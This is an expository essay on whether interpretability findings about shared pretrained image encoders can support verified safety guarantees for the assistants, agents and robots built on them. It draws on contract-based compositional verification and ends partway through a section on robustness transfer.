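# Can understanding a shared pretrained encoder support guarantees about the systems built on it?

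## Shared encoders, the systems built on them, and the claims made about them

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other programs can work with. Training a good one takes a very large collection of images, so developers rarely train their own. They download one of a few public encoders, often CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2, and build systems on it, such as an assistant that answers questions about photographs, a software agent that operates a computer from screenshots, or a robot that clears a table. Different products can therefore use the same encoder as their first stage.

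Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have examined these encoders closely. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports features in CLIP that respond to blond hair, to water in the background and to printed words. Findings like these are component claims, because they concern the encoder alone. Someone responsible for a robot wants a system guarantee, which is a statement that the whole machine meets a requirement in every situation in a stated set, or with a stated probability. An example is "The arm stops whenever a hand is in view." The question is whether component claims can help to establish such a guarantee.

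Studying a shared encoder could save work. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, set out to produce features "that work across image distributions and tasks without finetuning", and if one set of features serves every task unchanged, perhaps one careful study of them could serve every system too. But a blind spot in the encoder can turn up in every product built on it, and a mistake in the study can affect every team that relies on it. Developers also may not have checked that the encoder suits the job. Zeng and She (2026), in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, point out that three well-known robot policies inherited their encoders from earlier models without published tests of the alternatives.

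### What the encoder computes

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, the design that most of these encoders use. It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches $P$ pixels wide, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For example, an image 224 pixels square with 14-pixel patches gives 256 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector of fixed length, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called tokens.

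The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted mix of all the others (self-attention), and then a small network transforms each token separately. The "Large" version has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 307 million weights. The final layer still outputs one token per patch, but each can now carry information from anywhere in the picture.

Many tasks need a single vector for the whole image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add an extra token at the start of the sequence, the class token or CLS, and use its final state as that vector. The SigLIP family instead uses attention pooling, a learned weighted combination of the patch tokens. So "the encoder's representation" is ambiguous. A Large encoder with 256 patches and a class token produces 257 vectors after each of its 24 layers, more than 6,000 in all, and a finding about one may not hold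 for another.

The three encoders differ mainly in training. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The network learns to match each caption to its image within a large batch. SigLIP, from *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), is also trained to match captions to images, but it classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not. Oquab and colleagues trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without text. One copy of the network receives a cropped or partly masked image and is trained to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy, which receives a different crop or the image without the mask.

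Most larger systems take the patch tokens as input, but the original CLIP and SigLIP objectives score only the summary vector, so they shape the patch tokens indirectly. DINOv2 also has an objective for the patches.

### One encoder in three kinds of system

An assistant that accepts pictures is usually a vision-language model (VLM) with three parts. The encoder produces patch tokens. A connector, often a single matrix or a small network, converts each token to the vector length the language model uses. The language model processes the converted tokens together with the question and writes an answer.

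*PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google model of this type, which joins a SigLIP encoder with 400 million weights to the language model Gemma through a linear connector. At a resolution of 224 pixels, the connector passes all 256 of the encoder's final patch tokens to Gemma, but not the summary vector. Evidence about how well SigLIP classifies whole images therefore concerns a vector that Gemma never receives. Inside Gemma, image tokens can also attend to the prompt, so the vector for a given patch comes to depend on the question.

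LLaVA is an open assistant built on CLIP. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes its language model as receiving patch tokens from the first $l$ layers of CLIP. The paper's experiments on LLaVA use tokens after layer 22, which is before the end of the network.

Systems built on a shared encoder often freeze it, at least at first, meaning that its weights stay unchanged while the connector and perhaps the language model learn. Beyer and colleagues call this common practice and cite LLaVA among the examples. The reason is earlier evidence that joint training can degrade a good encoder. PaliGemma instead trains all its weights on a billion examples, but raises the encoder's learning rate slowly to limit damage from poor training signals while the language model adapts to images. In a comparison, freezing the encoder at this stage made no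 difference to scores after later fine-tuning, but leaving it trainable improved the model's predictions on tasks that need spatial understanding. Beyer and colleagues then fine-tune the whole model again for each end task, with the option of freezing parts of it, so "PaliGemma's encoder" can refer to any of several encoders derived from SigLIP.

A software agent that acts on screenshots can use the same three parts, but it outputs an instruction, such as a click at certain coordinates. Ordinary code carries out the instruction and returns a new screenshot. PaliGemma has most of the visual skills such an agent needs, though it is not one itself. Its vocabulary includes 1,024 tokens for positions in an image, and Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned it to describe app screens and to caption a single on-screen element marked with a box.

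Screens are full of small text, so resolution matters. On DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents, PaliGemma scores 43.7 at 224 pixels, 78.0 at 448 and 84.8 at 896, where the language model receives 4,096 image tokens. Each resolution has its own released weights, and the two larger versions had extra training, so an agent built on the 896-pixel version would contain a different encoder from one studied at 224. The agent also differs from the assistant in that its own clicks determine which screens it sees next, so an early error can lead it to images that no test set contained.

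A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, usually built from a VLM, that maps camera images and an instruction to motor commands. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. The model starts from PaliGemma's weights, so it also contains PaliGemma's image encoder, SigLIP. A second, smaller transformer of 300 million weights, the action expert, runs alongside the language model. It starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a sequence of 50 commands.

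In recent policies of this design, the action expert reads keys and values from the VLM, layer by layer, rather than SigLIP's output, as *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) explains. Each token's key determines how much weight other tokens give it, and its value is the content it passes on. Information flows only from the VLM to the expert. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) calls the VLM's understanding "a direct bottleneck" on the quality of the actions, since the expert has no other view of the scene. That is a good reason to study these keys and values, but they come from Gemma's layers, where image and instruction have already mixed, so a study of SigLIP alone leaves out the stage that produces them.

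The weights have also changed. After PaliGemma's training, π0.5 goes through 280,000 steps on robot and web data, then 80,000 more with the action expert attached. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) warns that training signals from a new, randomly initialised expert can disturb the image encoder and the language model, and proposes to block them. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), the successor π0.6 does so. Even with this block, called knowledge insulation, the encoder may change, because the VLM still learns to predict actions as discrete codes. The 2025 paper considers the block sensible only if the VLM does this.

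Much about a model can change while its architecture stays the same. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) took the VLM weights out of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and put them back into the standard PaliGemma program so that it would produce text again. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept SigLIP's architecture so that users could "simply swap out the encoder weights". In both cases the weights fit because their arrays have the right dimensions, but this does not guarantee that, for example, the 512th number in a vector still represents what it did before.

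OpenVLA passes each image through both SigLIP and DINOv2 (*OpenVLA*, 2024). It joins the two vectors for each patch end to end, and a small connector passes the result to the language model Llama 2, which outputs the robot's movement as tokens. Llama 2 therefore receives features from both encoders, so a claim about DINOv2 covers only part of its input. The developers also fine-tuned both encoders and found this "crucial", although earlier work on VLMs had favoured freezing them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise train every weight of the policies they compare in *VLM4VLA*. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a later variant, OpenVLA-OFT+, with added modules that adjust the features inside both encoders according to the instruction. The encoders' output then depends on the instruction as well as the image, so a claim of the form "this image produces this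 vector" no longer applies.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Most findings about encoders come from three tools. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier or regression trained on the encoder's vectors while the encoder stays fixed. Radford and colleagues used linear probes to compare CLIP with other models. If a probe can predict from the vectors whether a picture contains a hand, the vectors contain that information in a form that a simple model can use. But the probe may be relying on something that often appears with hands, such as sleeves, and the rest of the system may not use the information.

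A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each vector $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Joseph and colleagues, slightly rearranged:

$$x = b + \sum_{j} f_j(x)\, n_j + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $n_j$ is a fixed direction, called a feature. $f_j(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active for the input $x$, and it is zero for most features. The constant $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the part the dictionary does not capture. In its basic form, training minimises $\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j(x)|$, where a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a larger error.

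A person or a program names each feature afterwards, based on the images that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features* scores how similar those images are. In a test with 71 people and 1,000 questions, the majority agreed with the score's ranking 79% of the time. The score uses DINOv2 to measure similarity, so the evaluation of one encoder's features depends on another encoder.

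It is tempting to treat the error term as noise. The rest of the system reads $x$, though, with the error included. For a linear connector $W$ like PaliGemma's, the language model receives

$$Wx = Wb + \sum_j f_j(x)\, Wn_j + W\varepsilon(x),$$

and an argument that mentions only the features has left out the last term. Researchers commonly report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the vectors that the reconstruction accounts for. An $R^2$ of 0.9 leaves a tenth unexplained on average over the test images, and a single unusual image can do much worse. A proof would need an upper limit on $\|\varepsilon(x)\|$ for every input it covers, which $R^2$ does not supply.

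The choice of token matters too. Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 features active at once on CLIP's patch tokens, and a different pattern across layers for the class token. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features* trains most of its SAEs on class tokens but uses a separate set, trained on patch tokens, for its work with LLaVA. This is the right precaution, because an SAE trained on a vector that LLaVA never takes as input is of little use for understanding LLaVA.

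Steering tests whether a feature affects a model's output. The researcher sets $f_j$ to a chosen value while the model runs, rebuilds the vector and checks how the output changes. Joseph and colleagues did this for 12,000 features in one late layer of CLIP and measured the shift in CLIP's own probabilities over a vocabulary of concepts. Only 1,322 features passed their threshold for a concentrated effect. The others may do nothing, work only in combination, or represent something missing from the vocabulary. Researchers can also steer features inside systems built on an encoder, such as LLaVA.

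The tools also work on whole robot policies. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports more than 520 SAEs trained on five of them. Studying the whole policy avoids the worry that the encoder has changed since it was studied, but each policy then needs its own study, which loses the advantage that one study of a shared encoder could cover many systems.

### Four strengths of claim

For the robot that must stop when a hand comes into view, let $E(x)$ be the encoder's vectors for image $x$, and let $c(x)$ be true when $x$ shows a hand. The claim "the encoder understands hands" could mean any of four things.

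It could mean that hands are decodable, meaning that some probe $g$ gives the right answer, $g(E(x)) = c(x)$, on 99% of test images. This figure is an average over one set of images. OpenVLA makes about six decisions a second, so a 1% error rate would mean a mistake roughly every 17 seconds. In practice, the mistakes would probably cluster in conditions such as poor light or gloved hands, which is worse than if they were spread evenly.

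It could mean that a particular feature usually responds to hands. The standard evidence is that nearly all the images that activate the feature most strongly show hands, so $c(x)$ is likely to be true when $f_j(x)$ is large. But the robot needs the converse, that $f_j(x)$ is large whenever there is a hand, and the top images cannot establish this. For example, if the feature fired only for bare palms, its top images would all show hands, but it would miss a gloved hand.

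It could mean that changing the feature changes an output, for example that raising $f_j$ makes the robot stop more often. This is stronger in one respect, since it shows that something downstream uses the feature. But the result covers only the images and settings that the researchers tried, and the rebuilt vectors may be ones that no real image would produce.

Or it could mean that a property holds for every input in a set. For example, $g(E(x))$ reports a hand for every image $x$ in $X$, where $X$ contains all versions of a given photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a stated amount. Only this claim has the form of a guarantee. A single counterexample refutes it, whereas the other three can remain true despite any number of counterexamples, as long as they are rare in the test data.

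A guarantee may also be probabilistic, but 99% test accuracy can support one only if the test images are drawn independently from a specified distribution. If a probe makes no mistakes on 3,000 such images, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that distribution is below about 0.1%. This bound applies only to that distribution, encoder and probe, and fine-tuning a robot afterwards and moving it to a new kitchen may change all three.

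Having the right form is not enough either. Even a proof that $E(x)$ signals every hand in $X$ does not show whether the action expert stops the arm on that signal. Engineers who verify conventional systems deal with this by giving each part an assume-guarantee contract, a guarantee that the part will provide a stated property as long as its surroundings meet a stated assumption.

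## What a component claim must say to support a proof about the whole system

Contracts of this kind come from the study of concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once and can interfere with each other. Computer scientists already specified programs that run alone with a precondition, which must hold at the start, and a postcondition, which then holds at the end. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, extended the idea to processes that exchange messages, giving each process a pair of assertions. Stark (1986), in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, restates their definition as requiring a process to keep its own assertion true for at least one message longer than its surroundings keep theirs. Cliff Jones proposed similar "rely" and "guarantee" conditions in the same years, and Pnueli (1985), in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal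 Reasoning about Programs*, wrote such specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always or eventually.

### The basic rule

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write a contract as a triple, $\langle A\rangle\, M\, \langle P\rangle$. Here $M$ is a component, $A$ is an assumption about its surroundings and $P$ is a property. The triple is true if every system that contains $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$. The simplest rule for joining two components is

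$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\; M_1 \parallel M_2\; \langle P\rangle}$$

where $\parallel$ means that the components run together and "true" means that there is no assumption. The rule is easy to justify. $M_2$ satisfies $A$ whatever surrounds it, so it still does when $M_1$ surrounds it, and the joined system satisfies $A$. Since $M_1$ is part of that system, the system also satisfies $P$.

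The proof of the claim about $M_1$ needs to assume only $A$ about $M_2$. This makes the rule attractive for shared encoders. If $M_2$ is the encoder, one team could prove $A$ once, and every product whose other parts need only $A$ could reuse the proof.

The rule does not supply $A$, though. Using a complete description of $M_2$ as $A$ would be valid but would save no work. A useful assumption leaves out most of $M_2$ and keeps what $M_1$ needs to satisfy $P$. Păsăreanu and colleagues define the weakest assumption, which allows exactly those surroundings in which $M_1$ satisfies $P$. Their software finds a suitable assumption automatically for finite-state machines. A learning algorithm generates a candidate $A$, a model checker tests both premises, and each counterexample either helps correct the candidate or reveals a real fault in the system.

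The software does not carry over directly, because a language model that reads real-valued vectors is not a small finite-state machine. But we can still work in the same order, starting from the requirement and then working out what the rest of the system needs from the encoder. Interpretability researchers more often start from whatever features they find in the encoder and look for a use afterwards.

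### From "this feature responds to hands" to a contract

Suppose a robot arm shares a workbench with a person. Whenever a hand is within 20 cm of the gripper, the gripper must move at no more than 0.2 metres per second. A study of the robot's encoder reports that "this feature responds to hands". We can find what is missing from that claim by working backwards from the arm.

Say the gripper's top speed is 1 m/s, it brakes at 4 m/s², and hands move at no more than 1.5 m/s. The camera takes six images a second and the robot needs one more interval to process each, so up to a third of a second can pass before braking starts. In that time the gap between hand and gripper can shrink by $2.5 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.83$ m. Braking to 0.2 m/s takes another 0.2 seconds, during which the gripper covers 0.12 m and the hand 0.30 m. With the 20 cm from the requirement, the total is

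$$0.20 + 0.83 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 1.45 \text{ m}.$$

So the robot needs a warning for every hand within about 1.5 m of the gripper, but the claim about the feature doesn't include distance. The simplest fix is to slow the arm for any visible hand, whatever its distance, and to mount the camera so that it sees the whole 1.5 m zone. The encoder then only has to signal that a hand is visible, although the arm will sometimes slow for a hand across the room.

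"Responds" also needs a numerical threshold. Let $s(x)$ be the feature's activation on image $x$, and suppose the arm slows when $s(x) \ge 4$. Finally, the claim needs a set of inputs $X$, such as all images from this camera under the workshop's lighting. The component claim, which is one contract in a chain, is then that $s(x) \ge 4$ for every image $x$ in $X$ that shows a hand.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
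|---|---|---|
| Workbench and camera | Hands move at 1.5 m/s or less | Every image is in $X$, and any hand within 1.5 m of the gripper is visible |
| Encoder | The image is in $X$ | $s(x) \ge 4$ if the image shows a hand |
| Controller | It receives a signal of 4 or more whenever a hand is visible | It orders the arm to slow within a sixth of a second of the image |
| Arm | The order arrives | It brakes to 0.2 m/s at 4 m/s² from any speed up to 1 m/s |

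If every row holds, the requirement follows by arithmetic.

The claim in the encoder's row can be weaker if the zone is larger. If the study cannot rule out a missed image but can rule out two consecutive misses, the warning may come a sixth of a second later, and the zone has to grow by 0.42 m, to about 1.9 m. But if the study only shows that the feature catches 99% of hands, no zone is large enough, because that rate doesn't limit the number of consecutive misses.

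A feature that is always above 4 would also satisfy the contract, but the arm would always move slowly. To show that the robot is useful, we need a second claim, that $s(x)$ usually stays below 4 when no hand is visible. This claim only has to hold on average, because a false alarm slows the arm but doesn't injure anyone.

### The four conditions

Each step of the argument depends on something that "responds to hands" leaves open.

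The domain condition requires that the images the robot meets lie in $X$. This is hard to meet because $X$ has to be both useful and checkable. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, consider a similar case, a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. They split the requirement between the braking system and vehicle, which must stop in time once they receive the label "red", and the image classifier, which must supply that label. For the classifier, they propose grouping training images that are close together and share a label, then using a solver to check that the network gives that label to every possible input within a certain distance of the group's centre.

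The car is only an illustration. The experiments used handwritten digits and an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five numeric inputs and 300 hidden units. Starting from about 2.7 million labelled inputs for the aircraft network, the method proved 125 regions safe against every wrong label and 52 more safe against particular wrong labels. Even in these regions, the solver proves only that the network's answer is constant. The claim that the answer is also correct throughout a region is a hypothesis based on how densely the labelled examples fill that region.

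For inputs outside the proved regions, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest a run-time guard that triggers a fail-safe action. For example, the robot could slow down whenever an image falls outside $X$. If $X$ consists of small regions around stored photographs, a guard can test membership by measuring distances, but very few new photographs would pass, and the robot would probably be slow nearly all the time. If $X$ is "well-lit workshops with bare or gloved hands", it covers the robot's work, but nobody has a formula that decides whether an image belongs to it. I don't think better engineering will solve this problem, though some would say it will, but the contract at least makes the problem visible.

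The encoder in the robot must be the one in the study, or differ from it by no more than the claim allows. Some fine-tuning is therefore acceptable. If the studied encoder's activation is at least 5 on every image of a hand in $X$, and fine-tuning changes it by at most 1 on every image in $X$, the activation still meets the threshold of 4 on every image of a hand. A bound on the average change would not be enough, because the activation could still fall below 4 on some of those images.

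The interface condition requires the claim to be about the vectors that the rest of the system reads. An engineer can learn little about a robot built on PaliGemma from a hand feature in SigLIP's summary vector, because PaliGemma discards that vector. Also, if the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, the researchers' own software computes $s(x)$, and that software is normally not part of the robot. The robot's policy receives the full set of vectors, which is 262,144 numbers per image for a Large encoder with 256 patches, and it may combine them differently than the sparse autoencoder does.

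Lastly, the use condition says that the rest of the system must respond to the vectors in a way that meets the requirement. If an engineer installs the feature detector in the robot and connects it to the brakes with a few lines of ordinary code, the interface and use conditions are easy to check, and the proof depends mainly on the encoder's contract. If a learned policy is supposed to slow the arm by itself, the use condition becomes a claim about every combination of vectors with $s(x) \ge 4$, under every instruction and in every position of the arm. Steering covers only the cases tried, so it cannot rule out a case in which some other feature, perhaps one for a falling cup, outweighs the hand feature.

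This proof needs these conditions, but a robot may be safe without them. A light curtain that cuts the power when someone reaches in would protect that person even if the encoder had never represented a hand, but then studying the encoder would contribute nothing to the guarantee.

### When the parts depend on each other

The arm affects what the camera sees, but the chain of contracts runs only from the camera to the arm. If the arm moves too fast, the images blur and fall outside $X$. The encoder's contract therefore depends on the arm's behaviour, which in turn depends on the encoder.

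Păsăreanu and colleagues (2008) include a rule for such loops. For two components it has three premises:

$$\langle A_1\rangle\, M_1\, \langle P\rangle, \qquad \langle A_2\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A_1\rangle, \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1\, \langle A_2\rangle.$$

Let $M_1$ be the controller and arm, and $M_2$ the camera and encoder. Let $A_1$ be the assumption that every nearby hand produces a warning, and $A_2$ the assumption that the arm never exceeds 1 m/s. A speed limiter in the arm guarantees $A_2$ whatever the encoder outputs, so the third premise holds and the circular dependence between the assumptions doesn't invalidate the proof.

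Without a limiter, the reasoning may be circular, with each assumption resting only on the other. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, use a small example to show when such reasoning works. One process repeatedly copies the variable $d$ into $c$, another copies $c$ into $d$, and both variables start at 0. Each process can guarantee that its own variable is always 0 as long as the other's is. Both variables therefore stay at 0, because neither process can break its guarantee until the other has. The reasoning fails if the guarantee is "eventually becomes 1" instead of "is always 0". Each process can still guarantee that its own variable eventually becomes 1 if the other's does, but both variables stay at 0 for ever.

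The difference is that "always 0" is a safety property, meaning that if it fails, it fails at a definite instant, and "eventually 1" is not. Abadi and Lamport therefore use contracts in which, if the surroundings satisfy the assumption up to step $n$, the component satisfies its guarantee up to step $n+1$. Their theorem can then establish the guarantees of mutually dependent components one step at a time. Stark's rule covers "eventually" properties, but it requires every cycle of dependence to contain at least one condition that holds.

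For the robot, "the arm slows within a third of a second" is therefore a much more useful guarantee than "the arm slows eventually". This also matters for software agents. An agent's clicks are right only while its screens stay in $X$, which they do only while its clicks are right. We can handle this circularity by reasoning step by step if the agent is right on *every* screen in $X$. If it instead had an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it would get through 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

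### A fine-tuned encoder as a replacement part

Engineers replace parts constantly, and contract theory has a precise account of when a replacement is safe. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014), in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*, treat a contract $C$ as two sets, the environments in which a component may have to work and the implementations that count as correct. A new contract $C'$ refines $C$ if

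$$\text{env}(C') \supseteq \text{env}(C) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{imp}(C') \subseteq \text{imp}(C).$$

A part built to a refined contract must work everywhere the original contract required, and must guarantee at least as much. If the contracts for a system's parts are compatible, each supplier can substitute such a part without consulting the others, and the assembled system will still meet its overall contract.

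Suppose the encoder gives at least 4 for every hand in $X$. A version that gives at least 5 can replace it, and so can one that gives at least 4 for every hand in a larger set of images containing $X$. A version that guarantees only 3 or more can't, even if 3 separates hands from everything else, because the controller's threshold is 4. A version that needs a higher resolution than the robot's camera supplies isn't a valid replacement either.

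Fine-tuning usually aims at a better average score on a new task rather than at refinement. Suppose the original encoder missed 50 gloved hands in a test of 10,000 images, while the fine-tuned one misses 10 bare hands. The fine-tuned encoder scores better, but if the guarantee rested on the part of $X$ containing bare hands, the new encoder is not a refinement of the original, and the old proof no longer applies.

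When the encoder and the rest of the system train together, a claim about the encoder can become false even if the system's behaviour stays the same. Suppose training rotated all the encoder's vectors by a matrix $Q$ and changed the connector from $W$ to $WQ^{-1}$. The language model would receive $WQ^{-1}QE(x) = WE(x)$, as before, so the robot would act identically on every image. But every earlier finding that named a direction in the encoder's output would now name the wrong one. Refinement is therefore sufficient for keeping the old guarantee but not necessary for the system to be safe. A jointly trained system that fails the refinement test may well be safe, but showing this requires a new proof.

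All of this assumes that somebody wrote down the original contract. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) name incomplete descriptions of the conditions under which a part can be used as a recurring cause of failures between companies and their suppliers in industries such as carmaking and avionics. An encoder's supplier has a harder task than most, because it cannot know every product that will use the encoder. Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues address this problem for safety-critical software with two kinds of contract. A strong contract has assumptions that must hold wherever the component is used, while a weak one applies only in certain settings. An encoder's strong contract would cover image resolution and colour scaling. The claim about hands would belong in a weak contract that applies to workshops with this kind of lighting.

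### Properties that survive joining, and properties that do not

Some properties of a component carry over to any system that uses it. Differential privacy is the standard example. It limits what the output of a randomised program $M$ can reveal about any one person. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

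Suppose another program $g$ processes $M$'s output without access to the data. Its result lies in a set $T$ exactly when $M$'s output lies in $g^{-1}(T)$, and the inequality already covers that set. So the same bound holds for $g(M(D))$, for any such $g$.

The property survives because its definition covers every possible use of the output in advance. Some claims about encoders also have this form. If an encoder gives identical vectors for two images, no system that sees the images only through those vectors can treat them differently. This claim needs no use condition, but it does need the interface condition, because a second path could carry the difference between the images. In OpenVLA, for example, DINOv2 might distinguish two images that SigLIP cannot. A claim about what an encoder *fails* to represent can therefore settle something about the whole system more easily than a claim about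 what it represents. However, claims about what is missing help to show that a robot cannot meet a requirement, and are much less useful for showing that it does.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that fairness, by contrast, can be lost when fair classifiers are combined. Here a classifier is fair if it treats similar people similarly, where "similar" depends on the task. Suppose a website has one advertising slot. An employer's program would show a job advert to every qualified person. A grocery company's program picks 80% of parents and 10% of other people, which is reasonable for groceries, and it outbids the employer. A qualified parent then sees the job advert 20% of the time, while an equally qualified person without children sees it 90% of the time. Neither program has changed, so the unfairness comes from their competition for the slot. Similarly, "slow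 down near hands" and "catch the falling cup" may have to compete for control of a robot's arm.

Secrecy can fail even when nothing competes. In the late 1980s Daryl McCullough showed that two systems that are secure under definitions then in use can be insecure when joined. In a three-bit example, Component 1 receives a secret bit $s$ and draws a random bit $k$, and Component 2 draws a random bit $r$. They exchange $k$ and $r$ over a private channel. Component 1 then publishes $s \oplus k \oplus r$ and Component 2 publishes $k \oplus r$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Each published bit is random by itself and reveals nothing about what its component received, but combining the two with $\oplus$ gives $s$.

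John McLean later explained why the usual composition theorems do not cover this case. They apply to properties that a single run of a system either has or lacks, such as "$c$ is always 0". Secrecy depends on how the possible runs compare with one another, so looking at one run cannot reveal a violation. The theorem for loops likewise does not apply to a probe's 99% accuracy, because it relies on finding the first moment when something goes wrong, and an average does not identify one.

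### Whether understanding composes

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that interpretability is one of the properties that do not compose, meaning that understanding a system's parts and how they are connected does not necessarily give an understanding of the whole. Wentworth understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a compiler for it, and how to program and train a neural network on top. But this knowledge does not explain what goes on inside the trained network.

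In practice, the argument challenges the hope that thousands of researchers could each explain one small circuit in a network and then combine their explanations. The smaller the circuits, the more of the difficulty lies in combining the explanations, and nobody has a method for doing that.

The transistor example seems right as a point about understanding, and the contract view does not contradict it. But engineers do combine facts about transistors into guarantees about whole processors, for instance that a circuit adds two numbers correctly. These guarantees extend to the neural network, since they ensure that the chip will carry out its multiplications as programmed. Facts about transistors compose very well for the properties that engineers designed them to support, but slowing down near hands was never one of those properties, so the guarantees don't cover it.

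One reply to Wentworth relies on this. The reply is that people built the Linux kernel and modern chip factories from parts they understood, so with enough care they can choose to build systems that stay understandable. One objection is that even these systems surprise their makers, and that a general understanding of how a kernel works falls well short of a guarantee. Another, specific to pretrained encoders, is that training determines what the numbers in an encoder's output mean, whereas kernel developers choose their interfaces.

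Another reply is to explain only parts of the network. Its supporters want partial abstractions, each proven to match some piece of the network on a bounded set of inputs. One might prove, for example, that a certain circuit cannot activate a forbidden feature on those inputs. Supporters compare this to verifying a web browser, where nobody can prove that the browser will never crash, but people can prove that particular routines handle memory safely.

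Abstractions like these can compose if their domains fit together. Suppose one team proves that the encoder signals every hand in a set $X$ of workshop images, and another proves that the policy slows the robot for every signalled hand in a set $Z$ of vectors. Together, these results guarantee that the robot slows for every hand in $X$ only if the encoder maps all of $X$ into $Z$. If the second team built $Z$ from photographs of kitchens, both proofs can be correct without guaranteeing that the robot slows for hands in the workshop. So the reply answers Wentworth for one requirement at a time, and only after somebody has checked that the domains fit.

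On this view a shared encoder is a fairly favourable case, because dividing a robot at the encoder's output leaves only one boundary to describe, far fewer than dividing it into ten thousand circuits would. But it may be the wrong boundary. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that the divisions in a network's architecture need not match meaningful units of computation. For instance, the encoder might supply only edges and skin texture, and the language model might work out that they form a hand. The encoder would then have no hand feature for a contract to mention. Gauderis and colleagues also warn that if researchers divide a network badly, even perfect descriptions of the pieces will not together explain its behaviour.

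Gauderis and colleagues' own proposal uses category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how things combine. It builds on *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), which defines an interpretation as an assignment of human-friendly concepts to some or all of a model's parts. The proposal separates a model's wiring diagram from the functions its boxes compute. An explanation assigned through the diagram must agree with one based on the behaviour the boxes implement, which rules out labels that merely sound plausible.

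They also require an explanation to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild each component from it, to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. "This feature responds to hands" falls far short, because nobody could work out the feature's activation on a gloved hand from those words. The robot's contract would also fail, because it gives only a lower limit of 4 for images with hands, not an exact value. Leaving the exact value open is an advantage for a single guarantee, since the contract includes only what the requirement needs. Rebuilding every component is much more work, though it would serve requirements that nobody has thought of yet.

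Gauderis and colleagues state that recovering each component's mechanism "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". This is true if each match is exact. If the match only has to hold within a positive tolerance, the proof also needs a limit on how much later parts of the network can magnify earlier errors. Suppose each of an encoder's 24 layers adds an error of up to $\epsilon$ and can double any error it receives. The final error could reach $(2^{24} - 1)\,\epsilon$, almost 17 million times the tolerance for a single layer. If no layer magnifies errors, the limit is $24\,\epsilon$.

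## Theorems that carry an encoder property to a downstream predictor

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about predictors that add only one layer to a frozen encoder, which limits how much errors can grow. The theorems use a property of the encoder to bound how much worse the whole predictor can get when someone alters an image slightly, perhaps to cause a mistake.

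Let $g(x)$ be the encoder's vector for image $x$. A linear predictor has one row of weights $W_i$ for each class, computes that class's score as $f_i(x) = W_i \cdot g(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. An alteration $\delta$ may change every colour value in the image by up to a fixed amount $\epsilon$. In the main example $\epsilon$ is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

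### How much the loss can rise

The loss is $\log \sum_j e^{f_j} - f_y$, where $f_j$ is the score for class $j$ and $y$ is the correct class. It measures how far the predictor is from giving $y$ a probability of 1. The first theorem bounds the rise in loss in three steps.

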